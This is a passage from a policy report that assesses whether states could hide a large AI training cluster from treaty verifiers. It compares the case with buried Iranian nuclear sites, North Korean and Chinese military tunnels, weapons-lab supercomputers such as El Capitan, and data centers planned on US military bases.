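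American cruise missiles struck the entrances to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran kept enriched uranium. Such strikes can shut a site without destroying what is inside. By November 2025 Iran had reopened the northern entrance and put thick barriers in front of it, apparently to block missiles flying straight at the door.

A buried data center would be easier to disable than a centrifuge hall because it needs far more power and cooling from outside. An attack on Natanz's power network in April 2021 damaged centrifuges inside the halls, according to Noon Post. The 2025 strikes destroyed the site's main power supply and backup generators. Afterwards, Iran scattered at least 19 chillers around the grounds. Albright and colleagues think it did this to protect valuable equipment that would be hard to replace.

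The chips might survive, however. Fast-spinning centrifuges can break when the power fails suddenly, whereas a computer can usually restart, and a training run can resume from its last saved copy. A state could also truck the servers elsewhere. A strike on the substation might therefore stop the reference site for months without ending the project.

Depth also hides the damage. The IAEA said it expected "very significant damage" at Fordow, but no inspector has gone in to check. Since June 2025 the agency has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran says it won't discuss resuming inspections while it is under threat of attack. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, potentially enough for ten bombs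 if enriched further. Inspectors normally check such material every month but haven't been able to verify it since the strikes.

Rock did not protect Fordow once Iran's enemies knew the site in detail, but the attack left outsiders knowing less about Iran's program than before. Bombing to enforce an AI agreement could involve the same trade-off, perhaps a worse one, since chips are easier to move than a damaged centrifuge plant.

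### Pickaxe Mountain

A mountain just south of Natanz holds newer tunnels that the strikes did not visibly damage. In 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz, Iran announced it would build a replacement in the mountains nearby. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso write in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that their institute has monitored the site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, since digging began in late 2020. They considered it unfinished in June 2025, which may be why nobody bombed it.

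Analysts know a lot about its exterior. It has four tunnel entrances, each 6 meters wide and 8 meters high, according to an Associated Press story republished by the news agency UNB. Water runs steadily out of one of them, possibly because the builders hit difficult rock. A wall surrounds the whole mountain, including a separate set of tunnels from 2007 whose purpose Iran has never explained. A truck left the area of the 2007 tunnels four days before the American strikes. Iran may have moved something valuable there, but the image of the truck doesn't confirm it.

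Many reports put the new halls 80 to 100 meters down, an estimate based largely on the spoil heaps. Bermudez points out that a tunnel produces the same amount of rock whether it runs upward, downward or level. A depth estimate therefore needs other evidence, such as the slope of the tunnel.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. That June, Iran promised in a memorandum with the United States to maintain the status quo in its nuclear program. Satellite images showed that work at Pickaxe continued at a high rate anyway, and Bermudez found more road activity there in 2026 than in any of the previous six years. According to DW, The Wall Street Journal reported in June that Israeli intelligence believed Iran might have moved thousands of centrifuges into the complex. Bermudez could not confirm or refute this from images, but doubted that Iran was enriching uranium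 during so much construction.

The IAEA has never been inside Pickaxe Mountain. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in September that images showed movement around the site but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside (Ynet, *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*, 2026). In late November, President Trump said the United States would "definitely" hit Pickaxe if it resumed large-scale strikes (Cook, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, 2026).

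Cook's article covers a second set of tunnels, near Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe and Isfahan. Visible work began in December 2025. An independent researcher in Israel first spotted the site in satellite images, according to Gooya News' *یک سایت زیرزمینی بزرگ و مشکوک در حال ساخت در اصفهان شناسایی* (2026). So one person with access to commercial images found a large new underground site within a year. Nobody outside Iran has established what the site is for. One analyst thinks it could be a missile base, and the Institute for Science and International Security says it can't rule out a nuclear purpose.

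A verifier would have an easier job finding the reference site, because a 150 MW supply is too large to pass as power for lighting and ventilation. Images of a finished site with no sign of a large power source, exhaust or water pipe would be decent evidence against a large data center, although they might miss a buried cable.

### How far the precedents reach

One reason for optimism is that outsiders found both Natanz and Fordow before either had produced anything useful for a weapon. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the early inspection system for the Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed mainly to check declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but in every known case, others discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it had a bomb. The stronger system that followed, which makes it easier to inspect suspicious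 places, has had no known major failure.

As far as is publicly known, nobody found Fordow by its electricity use or heat, so the discovery of this 0.3 MW plant doesn't show that intelligence agencies would surely find a 150 MW one. The detailed design information suggests that the source was people or documents. A bigger project would also be easier to find this way, because more people would know about it. The United States still puts a high value on informants. It recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, even though satellites photograph the country constantly.

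Pessimists can reasonably object that detection can be slow. Seven years passed between the first digging at Fordow and the public announcement. Foreign governments knew earlier, though they haven't said exactly when, but inspectors couldn't enter until the site was made public. Between March 2007 and November 2009, the IAEA made 31 unannounced inspections at Natanz while Iran was building Fordow. Enrichment is slow enough that some delay in detection is tolerable. A data center could finish a forbidden training run within days or months of being switched on, so a warning that comes years after the digging starts might be too late.

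The other problem is that known cases are, by definition, the ones somebody found. If verifiers eventually find a fraction *p* of all secret sites, the number they miss is roughly:

missed sites = found sites × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If each secret site has a 90% chance of being found, finding two implies that about 0.2 were missed, compared with eight if the chance is 20%. The histories of Natanz and Fordow don't show which rate is closer to the truth. The IAEA recognized this problem in 2009, when it wrote that the late declaration of Fordow reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared facilities.

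Occasionally outsiders see a whole program and can count what they missed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found an enrichment effort far larger than anyone had expected. The Iranian archive helped lead inspectors to several small undeclared sites from the early 2000s, where they later found uranium particles, but no public evidence shows that it revealed another enrichment plant on the scale of Fordow. The Iranian case is some evidence that large sites are more likely to be discovered than small ones.

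A more recent case suggests the opposite. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a third enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels there. But according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The plant may have been little more than an empty hall, and intelligence agencies may know more than the IAEA does. Still, the public learned of the plant because Iran announced it.

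All this happened in Iran, which several capable intelligence services have watched closely for decades. The United States and China, the states most able to build a secret AI cluster, each have far more construction, industry and military land than Iran in which to hide one. A verifier would probably start with fewer well-placed informants in either country's AI program than Israel had in Iran's nuclear program, and should not assume it could match Israel's record.

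## Tunneling programs in North Korea, China and Iran

North Korea, China and Iran have each dug out far more rock for their armed forces than the reference site would require, so excavation alone wouldn't stop any of them from building it. Outsiders know much less about what the tunnels contain. A large AI cluster would also need electricity and chips.

### North Korea

Estimates of the number of underground sites in North Korea range from about 2,500 to 14,000, largely because people count different things. *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (Bogle, 2022) puts the number that analysts have publicly verified at over 2,500. Most are artillery positions, factories, storehouses, air bases and missile bases. The highest estimates also include bomb shelters under apartment buildings, which are hard to see in commercial satellite images.

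Stars and Stripes' *US has mapped North Korean underground escape facilities* reports an American estimate of 6,000 to 8,000 underground facilities. The South Korean major who made the estimate public wrote in a military journal in 2015 that the US military relied completely on defectors' memories, which might be inaccurate. The Seattle Times' *Thousands of North Korean tunnels hide arms secrets* (2003) cites an unnamed South Korean intelligence source for a figure of several hundred large underground factories and more than 10,000 smaller facilities. Bogle's count is the most reliable of these because others can look up the locations on a map, though it surely misses some.

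Missile bases are among the better-documented sites. CSIS (2025) published satellite images of one at Sinpung-dong and estimated that North Korea has 15 to 20 ballistic missile bases it has never declared.

Some of the underground factories may be very large. Bogle estimates that the Tonghungsan Machine Plant, which probably makes missile parts, has at least 291,000 square meters of underground space, nearly ten times the floor area of the reference site. But Bogle got that figure by connecting entrances and spoil heaps on a map, so it is closer to the area the site spans than to its actual floor area.

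At another site, Sonjesan, four entrances enclose 95,700 square meters, and the visible spoil comes to at least 100,000 cubic meters. Allowing for 50% swelling, that spoil came from about 67,000 cubic meters of solid rock. Halls 5 meters high with that volume would cover only about 13,000 square meters, a seventh of the enclosed area. Either most of the hill is still solid or trucks took a lot of the rock away. Bogle says that many North Korean sites have no spoil heaps because the builders removed them to hide how much they had dug.

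A site's purpose can stay secret even when its existence is public. Hagap, in the mountains north of Pyongyang, became public in 1998 as a suspected uranium enrichment plant. In 2022 Bogle still didn't know what it was, but thought it might be a bombproof national archive.

The suspected enrichment plant at Kangson is a large above-ground hall on the edge of Pyongyang. American intelligence had reportedly suspected it for years before the public heard of it in 2018, and some analysts thought it might only make centrifuge parts. In 2024 North Korea released photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges, and the IAEA judged the room consistent with Kangson's main building. So a government with thousands of tunnels seems to have put one of its most sensitive plants in an ordinary-looking industrial building. This fits Teague and colleagues' view that a cluster would be easier to hide in such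 a building than in a mine. But an enrichment plant like Kangson or Fordow needs very little electricity.

### China's Underground Great Wall

China's missile force has spent decades building tunnels, which Chinese media call the Underground Great Wall. Most of the foreign debate about them began with Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, who led a team of students who studied Chinese military documents, satellite images and television dramas made by the missile force.

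The estimate that China's tunnels are 3,000 miles (about 5,000 kilometers) long came from China, though people often credit it to Karber. In Talk of the Nation's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011), Karber said he was astonished when China announced the number in December 2009, about 15 months into his team's work. *China's "Underground Great Wall" and Nuclear Deterrence* (Hsiao, 2009) traces it to reports in a Chinese military newspaper, the state news agency and a Hong Kong daily.

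No outsider has published a measurement that confirms the tunnels' length, and China had a reason to exaggerate it. In the Belfer Center's *China's Underground Great Wall*, the nuclear analyst Hui Zhang argues that Beijing revealed the tunnels to convince potential attackers that its missiles would survive a first strike. Press reports are also imprecise about depth. One analyst put the network's outermost layer 1,000 meters down, while the same coverage used a term that usually means a few hundred feet.

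The evidence that China has a very large, long-running tunneling program is much stronger. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) says that China has thousands of underground military facilities and builds more each year. It dates the expansion to the mid-to-late 1980s and says that American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War and in Yugoslavia made the work more urgent.

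If the announced length is right and the tunnels average 6 meters wide and 6 meters high, their volume is:

5,000,000 × 6 × 6 = 180 million cubic meters

That much excavation would be enough for 375 reference sites, or 15 a year for 25 years. Even if China overstated the tunnels' length tenfold, its missile force could have dug one or two reference sites a year.

### What the tunnels might hold

Karber also raised the possibility that the tunnels held about 3,000 nuclear warheads, roughly ten times the usual estimate. Karber based this partly on Chinese military writings that describe keeping missiles about a mile apart underground, so 3,000 miles of tunnel would have room for 3,000 missiles. Karber said repeatedly that no outsider knew the real number.

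Critics mostly accepted that the tunnels existed but disputed that their length implied a large arsenal. Acton (2011), in *The "Underground Great Wall"*, pointed out that the United States once planned to build 4,600 silos for 200 missiles and shuttle the missiles between them, so that an attacker would have to hit every silo. By the same logic, a long tunnel can protect a small arsenal, and most of the tunnel should be empty.

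In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis criticized Karber's sources. A figure of 2,350 warheads had passed from a Hong Kong magazine to an anonymous online discussion in 1995, then to a student's essay, and then to the Chinese blog posts that Karber cited. The magazine had apparently adapted its details from an American's 1986 article in a naval journal.

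Lewis then estimated the arsenal from plutonium, because "nuclear weapons are not made with tunnel spoil." Leaked US government estimates put China's production at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes, and a warhead needs perhaps 4 to 8 kilograms, so China probably had no more than 375 warheads, and at most 700. The Defense Department's later estimates are closer to Lewis's than to Karber's. They put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at over 600 in 2024, after a rapid expansion.

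A verifier who wants to know how much computing China could hide should start with the number of chips it could have, as Lewis started with plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling of a million unaccounted-for chips worldwide is more informative than tunnel length. But it is a weaker limit than Lewis's because chip production is still growing, whereas China had stopped making military plutonium by the early 1990s.

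### The 816 plant

China never finished the tunneling project most relevant to a data center. Karber told Talk of the Nation about a reactor complex for making weapons material, with 21 kilometers of tunnels under a mountain, that outsiders knew nothing about for 25 years. His description matches the 816 plant near Chongqing. Soldiers started digging it in the 1960s, and the government canceled it in 1984. Parts of it are now open to tourists, which is hard to reconcile with the Washington Times (2023) description of it as a reserve weapons complex with underground reactors.

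A plutonium reactor typically releases hundreds of megawatts of heat, so the plant's designers had to plan for power and cooling on at least the scale of the reference site. Missile tunnels are not comparable in this respect. The plant also shows that a state could once hide a huge excavation from the public for decades, though American intelligence may have known more than it published.

But the reactors never ran, so no warm water left the mountain for anyone to notice. Most of the digging also took place before commercial satellites could photograph the site in detail. Today amateurs can get detailed images, although Karber told The Washington Times that China now obscures sensitive bases on Google Maps and similar services. That would hinder amateurs more than governments with their own satellites.

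### Beijing Military City

In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. According to the Spanish version, El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar*, the site covers about 600 hectares (1,500 acres), and construction began in mid-2024. American intelligence officials think it will be a wartime command center with bunkers for China's leaders. Some analysts reportedly call it Beijing Military City.

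There is good evidence that this is a military project. The site has deep excavations, signs forbidding entry and a checkpoint, and a local shopkeeper called it a military area. A commercial development of that size would normally leave some trace on the Chinese internet, but this site had left none. The evidence for bunkers is a little weaker. A former US imagery analyst, quoted in Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025), referred to "possible underground facilities" joined by "possible underground passageways", and some experts doubted that the ground was suitable for them.

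The claim that the complex is ten times the size of the Pentagon is also less impressive than it sounds, because it seems to compare the new site's land area with the Pentagon's floor area. The Pentagon has roughly 150 acres of floor space but stands on only about 34 acres.

Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the complex could be cover for a secret program to build artificial general intelligence. The argument has several parts:

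- A command center gives China an obvious reason for heavy security, and so a plausible denial.
- The site is big enough for a very large data center and has room to expand.
- Training works best on a single campus, because chips at distant sites lose time waiting for each other.
- Nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.

Security is the best of these points, since guards and underground construction wouldn't seem unusual at a command center. The land is much weaker evidence. Webster compares the site with a 92-acre data center campus that Meta is planning in Louisiana, but 92 acres is about the planned floor space, and Meta's land there is larger than the whole Beijing site. The reference site also needs only 3 hectares of halls, which many places in China have room for.

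The lake would probably make the heat easier to find. If a lake had a surface of one square kilometer and lost about 35 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, the reference site would warm it by:

150,000,000 ÷ (35 × 1,000,000) ≈ 4°C

A gigawatt campus would warm the lake by nearly 30°C at that rate, though evaporation would make the actual rise smaller. Even the smaller rise could leave open water in a Beijing winter, when other lakes nearby are frozen.

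Webster acknowledges that no public evidence shows large AI computing there, based on what the article calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. The article adds that a government with a secret program would try to hide the evidence, which is true but applies equally to every other closed site in China. For now, the AI theory is a suggestion about what the complex could hold. A large new substation, or cooling equipment far beyond what a command center needs, would be a reason to take it more seriously.

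American intelligence is also watching the site closely, so it would be an odd place to hide the existence of a data center, though a less odd place to hide what the data center is used for.

### Iran's missile cities

Iran keeps much of its missile force in tunnels that its officials call missile cities, and state television has shown commanders touring them. Vujanovic (2026) reports in *Iran's 'missile cities'* that European companies supplied tunnel-boring machines for civilian projects in Iran. The military may also have used them. A verifier could track sales of these machines, but tunnels can be blasted without them, and a country building subways and water tunnels has a legitimate reason to buy them.

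The Alma Center, an Israeli research group, judged in *Iran* (2026) that above-ground damage from the June 2025 war had put Iran's large missile launch bases out of action only temporarily. The bases fared worse at the start of the 2026 war. To Vima's *Iran’s Underground ‘Missile Cities’ Have Become One of Its Biggest Vulnerabilities*, a Wall Street Journal report from the war's first week, describes American and Israeli aircraft circling over dozens of the bases and hitting launchers as they came out to fire. Heavy bombers apparently sealed some weapons inside.

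Gulf News' *Analysis of satellite images suggests Tehran has reopened most tunnel entrances* reports CNN's finding that, within about two months of the fighting ending, Iran had used bulldozers, loaders and dump trucks to reopen 50 of the 69 tunnel entrances struck at 18 underground sites. Experts quoted in GDN Online thought around 1,000 missiles were still underground, probably with little damage.

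Construction has continued since. In October, *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reported new construction at an airbase with underground hangars and taxiways. *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) relays a BBC report of new digging near two major missile sites in November.

This is strong evidence that tunnels can protect missiles, but almost no evidence that Iran can hide tunnels, since its enemies knew the locations of dozens of bases and many of their entrances. A missile can also still work after two months behind a blocked entrance, whereas a cluster can't run without cooling.

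Underground factories would be a closer parallel to data centers than missile storage is, since machine tools need power and ventilation. PressTV's *Beneath the surface* (2026) says Iran's underground complexes sustain missile production as well as storage. But PressTV is Iranian state media, which has a strong incentive to tell Iran's enemies that bombing won't stop production.

### From missile tunnels to data centers

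Karber describes a typical Chinese missile complex as 10 kilometers of tunnels with about one opening per kilometer. If lights and fans used 100 watts per meter, which is only a guess, the complex would draw 1 MW. The reference site needs 150 times as much. A missile tunnel would therefore provide the underground space and perhaps the guards, but very little of the electrical and cooling equipment that the site needs.

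The three countries differ far more in electricity and chips than in their ability to dig. The power figures here are approximate, and Iran's is from before the 2026 war:

| | Average electricity output | Share the reference site would take | Source of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 3 GW | 5% | Smuggling |
| Iran | 40 GW | 0.4% | Smuggling |
| China | Over 1,100 GW | About 0.01% | Huawei and other domestic makers, imports, smuggling |

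The reference site would use one-twentieth of North Korea's electricity, and the country already has chronic shortages. The same share of American output would be about 25 GW. Chips as efficient as those projected for Google's Omaha campus in 2028 would cut the load to 24 MW, under 1% of North Korea's output, but the country would have to smuggle in some of the world's newest and most closely watched hardware. The servers and networking for the H100 version would cost about $3 billion at Epoch AI's prices. North Korean hackers have stolen more than that in cryptocurrency over the years, so getting 12,500 servers into the country unnoticed may be harder than paying for them.

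Iran could supply 150 MW more easily, although it has had summer blackouts and its power stations are exposed to attack. It would have the same trouble getting chips, and at least two hostile intelligence services watch it closely.

The case that a country could build a hidden AI data center is by far the strongest for China. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is already about as big as the reference site, and Tencent has dug server halls into a hill. A Reuters review of patents and procurement records, carried by TechCentral, found that China's army still uses and seeks Nvidia chips, including models under US export controls. None of this shows that China has a secret cluster, but it has everything needed to build one, while North Korea and Iran mainly have the tunnels.

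Breaking the strictest proposed limit would take about 230 H100s, which any of the three governments could run in an ordinary basement. A tunneling program would add little to a violation that small, so the differences between the three countries' programs would hardly matter.

China's existing tunnels could still make a verifier's work harder, because there would be thousands of places to consider. The verifier could rule out sites without enough power and cooling for a data center. If there were 3,000 underground sites and only 1% had both tens of megawatts of power and a way to release the heat, 30 would be left to investigate, a manageable number if China let inspectors into them.

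## Weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and military bases as AI sites

A state could put the reference site inside a weapons laboratory, an intelligence agency or a military base and say that the work inside is secret. If that kept inspectors out, the state could let satellites photograph the roof and the substation, and it wouldn't need to hide the site by digging a tunnel, burying cables or disguising warm water.

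Rivals already watch closed sites, so for any large new building there, the state would need an explanation it could keep giving for years. Weapons laboratories can say they need computers to simulate warheads, which is a good explanation because it is often true. Nuclear powers that no longer test warheads simulate them on some of the world's largest computers.

### What governments already run

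The best-documented of these computers is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Livermore designs nuclear weapons and shares the machine with two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. Livermore's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each combining a graphics processor with an ordinary one. Together they provide about 44,000 H100-equivalents. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the June supercomputer ranking, reports that El Capitan drew 29.7 MW during its ranking test. That figure probably excludes most of the cooling.

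Outsiders know this because the laboratory chose to publish it. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) includes photographs of the chips arriving and a chart of users' jobs, sorted by size. The chart stops at March 16, 2025, because the laboratory moved El Capitan to its classified network that month. The laboratory doesn't normally allow phones in the machine room, but it made an exception on dedication day for the reporter who wrote ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025).

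Los Alamos, in New Mexico, has a much smaller machine called Venado, with about 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each roughly equal to one H100. It also moved to a classified network in early 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. Los Alamos is due to get a newer classified system, Mission, in 2027. Livermore has become the main data center for a new classified computing hub that serves the whole weapons complex (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Another new machine there will do some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

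The Energy Department's largest planned AI system, Solstice, is at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which mostly does open research. Solstice was announced in October 2025 and would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they would provide about 230,000 H100-equivalents, over twice the reference site's capacity.

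Much less is public about the National Security Agency's data center at Bluffdale, Utah. Its planned power was about 65 MW, enough for some 43,000 H100s, but the agency built it in the early 2010s mainly to store and process intercepted communications. The chips it holds now are not publicly known. In 2014 the agency objected when a newspaper asked the city for the center's water records, arguing that people could use them to work out its computing power. The objection was reasonable, since a site that evaporated water to remove 65 MW of heat would use about 2,300 cubic meters a day.

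These machines are small by commercial standards. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 25 times El Capitan's computing capacity. The public record shows that several closed sites have the staff, power and cooling to run tens of thousands of AI chips, but not that any government already has a frontier-scale AI cluster at a classified site.

### Chinese machines and the public ranking

The TOP500 list is a poor guide to China's supercomputers, because owners decide whether to submit their machines. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says that China stopped submitting systems in 2023, after years of American export controls. Foreign specialists believe that China had already built, but never submitted, at least two machines of El Capitan's class, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

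In June 2026 China submitted LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, to the TOP500 ranking, where it debuted in first place. The center is civilian, but the United States put it on an export blacklist in 2021 for allegedly helping China's military. LineShine draws 42 MW, more than El Capitan. It was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that "No other big system from China was reported". China had 18 systems on that list and the United States 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

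A machine missing from the list isn't evidence of a secret AI program, though. Most big American cloud companies don't submit their AI clusters either, and one expert Reuters interviewed thought LineShine wouldn't make the top five if they did.

LineShine also has no advanced AI chips. On a benchmark that mixes 64-bit and lower-precision arithmetic, which resembles AI work more closely than the main ranking test, it reached 7.9 exaflops (7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. IT-Online attributes this modest result to a design that uses only ordinary processors. But if LineShine trained a model at that speed for 90 days, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal. It would probably manage less in practice, but an agreement that counted only specialized AI chips would not cover it at all.

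### What El Capitan could train

AMD gives the MI300A a peak speed of 980.6 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, almost the same as an H100. Suppose the laboratory used the whole machine to train one model for 90 days, at 35% of that speed:

44,544 × 980.6 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about six times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. Here is how it compares with the limits in the proposed agreements:

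| Training limit | Time for El Capitan to reach it | Size of a 90-day run compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 hours | 120 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 8 days | 12 times |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 2 years | 12% |

El Capitan's peak speed of 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second is also more than four times the cap in *A Narrow Path*, but less than half the cap in *Keep the Future Human*. So under most of these proposals, a government could commit a serious violation on a computer it already owns and has shown to journalists.

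El Capitan's chip count is well supported. TOP500 lists 11.34 million cores, and each chip has 252 (24 ordinary cores and 228 graphics units), which gives about 45,000 chips. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 45,056 after the laboratory added a cabinet for the November 2025 test. The difference is too small to matter here.

The 35% is much less certain. It stands for utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. Published figures vary widely:

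| Training run | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Google's PaLM | 6,144 Google TPUs | 46% |
| Open research models on new German supercomputers | Hundreds of H100-class chips | 32–40% |
| Beam's pretraining | Nvidia B300s | 21%, or 18% counting restarts |
| Turkish legal models on Spain's MareNostrum 5 | Nvidia H100s | 19–21% |

The PaLM figure appears in *MLSYSIM* (2026), and the others come from *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Mecellem Models* (2026). The German and Spanish results are the most relevant because they also come from publicly funded supercomputers that serve many kinds of research. Judging by these results, 35% is achievable but in the upper half of the range.

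As another check on utilization, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops in a mixed-precision benchmark on about 43,800 chips, or 39% of their 16-bit peak. The benchmark mostly multiplies very large matrices, as training does, but it is simpler than a training run that has to last for months. Even at 20% utilization, El Capitan would perform 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, seven times the 10²⁵ limit, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

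### Why a physics machine may train less efficiently

Weapons simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The MI300A can do up to 122.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second, nearly twice as many as an H100, but the circuits for these operations contribute little to training. The chip's ordinary processor cores also take up space and use power. AMD sells a related chip for AI, the MI300X, which replaces those cores with more graphics hardware and is about a third faster.

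The peak speed already reflects these design choices, but the network could reduce the share of that speed a training run achieves. El Capitan's chips sit in groups of four, and data going beyond a group has to cross a slower network. In Nvidia's standard AI racks, 72 chips exchange data directly. Training a large model takes a lot of communication at every step, so El Capitan's chips would probably spend more time waiting for data.

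Software is another handicap, because most developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips first. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested how quickly single chips could multiply large matrices. The best result on Frontier, an older AMD machine at Oak Ridge, was 65% of the advertised peak, compared with 90% on Perlmutter, an Nvidia machine. If El Capitan's chips had the same 65% ceiling, training at 35% of the advertised peak would use over half of the achievable speed.

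A determined government could fix some of this by hiring good engineers, and Livermore has already started using El Capitan for AI. Brad Wallin, the lab's deputy director for strategic deterrence, said in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that AI wasn't the reason for buying the machine but that it had turned out to be "pretty useful" for exploring AI techniques. Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) lists studying how language models could serve national security as part of the machine's expected future work.

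The bigger obstacle may be the machine's other users. A 90-day run on every chip would stop weapons simulations for all three laboratories, and hundreds of people would know that something had displaced their work, though outsiders might not notice. A state with a secret AI program would presumably prefer to run it on a separate machine.

### Commercial data centers on military land

Until recently, a data center on an American base probably served the military. The government is now inviting companies to build commercial data centers on its bases.

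The Energy Department acted first. In July 2025, it chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah. Savannah River and Oak Ridge still do nuclear weapons work. Paducah used to enrich uranium by the same electricity-intensive method that Verkh Neyvinsk once used.

That October the Air Force asked for proposals to build AI data centers at several bases, including Robins in Georgia, with a deadline of November 14 (SamSearch, 2025). In January the Army offered land for data centers at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. The notice describes the land as "non-excess", meaning that the Army would lease it out without giving it up (SAM Daily, 2026). An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that any resulting data center leases would be the first on Army installations.

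In March the Army conditionally chose developers for two of the bases, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on 1,384 acres (560 hectares) at Fort Bliss, in Texas. CyrusOne, a data center company, would build at Dugway, a remote part of Utah where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. The Association of Defense Communities' *Army Opens Two Contracts for Data Centers* (2026) lists the Dugway site at 1,201 acres and reports that both projects should be finished by 2029. Either site has room for far more computing than El Capitan provides.

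The largest offer so far came on November 19, 2026, the date J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) gives for the Army's solicitation. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists the nine bases:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
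- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

Companies have until January 18, 2027 to apply for a 25-year lease. The Army wants power plants with data centers beside them. It will consider a power plant alone, but "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered," according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026).

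The power requirement could make verification harder, because data centers with their own power plants may leave few utility records. Each leased site must also be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. If the reference site relied on diesel for this, it would store 12,600 cubic meters, or 420 tanker loads. Large fuel tanks and generators on a base would then have a routine commercial explanation.

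These are still mostly plans. The November offer has no winners yet, and the March agreements were only the start of negotiations. Some of the projects will probably fall through.

### Burying small modules

In October 2026, the American companies Traysar and Armada announced that they would explore putting AI data centers underground for the US military, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026), which cites a Datacenter Dynamics story. Traysar has built Terminus, a truck-mounted drilling rig for making underground spaces quickly, and Armada makes data centers in transportable modules. The buried modules would run AI, command systems and communications, cut off from outside networks if necessary.

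Armada's two largest modules draw 1.77 and 10 MW, enough for about 1,200 and 6,700 H100s at the reference site's 1.5 kW per chip. The companies haven't said which module they would bury. Matching the reference site would take 85 of the smaller modules or 15 of the larger, but even one of the smaller modules could hold about three times as many H100s as needed to exceed the strictest proposed limit in 90 days at 35% utilization.

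The companies stress protection from attack, but they also describe the computing as hidden. They would link many buried modules into what they call a Sovereign AI Grid, so that important work never depended on a single location. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of split cluster. A 1.77 MW module that released its heat into the air would need an exhaust opening of only about 10 square meters, and almost any building on a base could have one that size.

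So far the project consists of a partnership and a drilling rig, and no buried data center is operating yet. The modules might not be good for training, since training one model across many of them would require links that could survive the same attack. Small, isolated sites are better suited to running finished models near troops. But if armies start burying modules like these routinely, an inspector who finds one will need to find out how many others there are.

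### What outsiders can't tell from the fence

A verifier could use satellite images to estimate the power of a data center at Fort Bliss about as well as at any other commercial site. Ownership, workload and the number of chips are much harder to establish.

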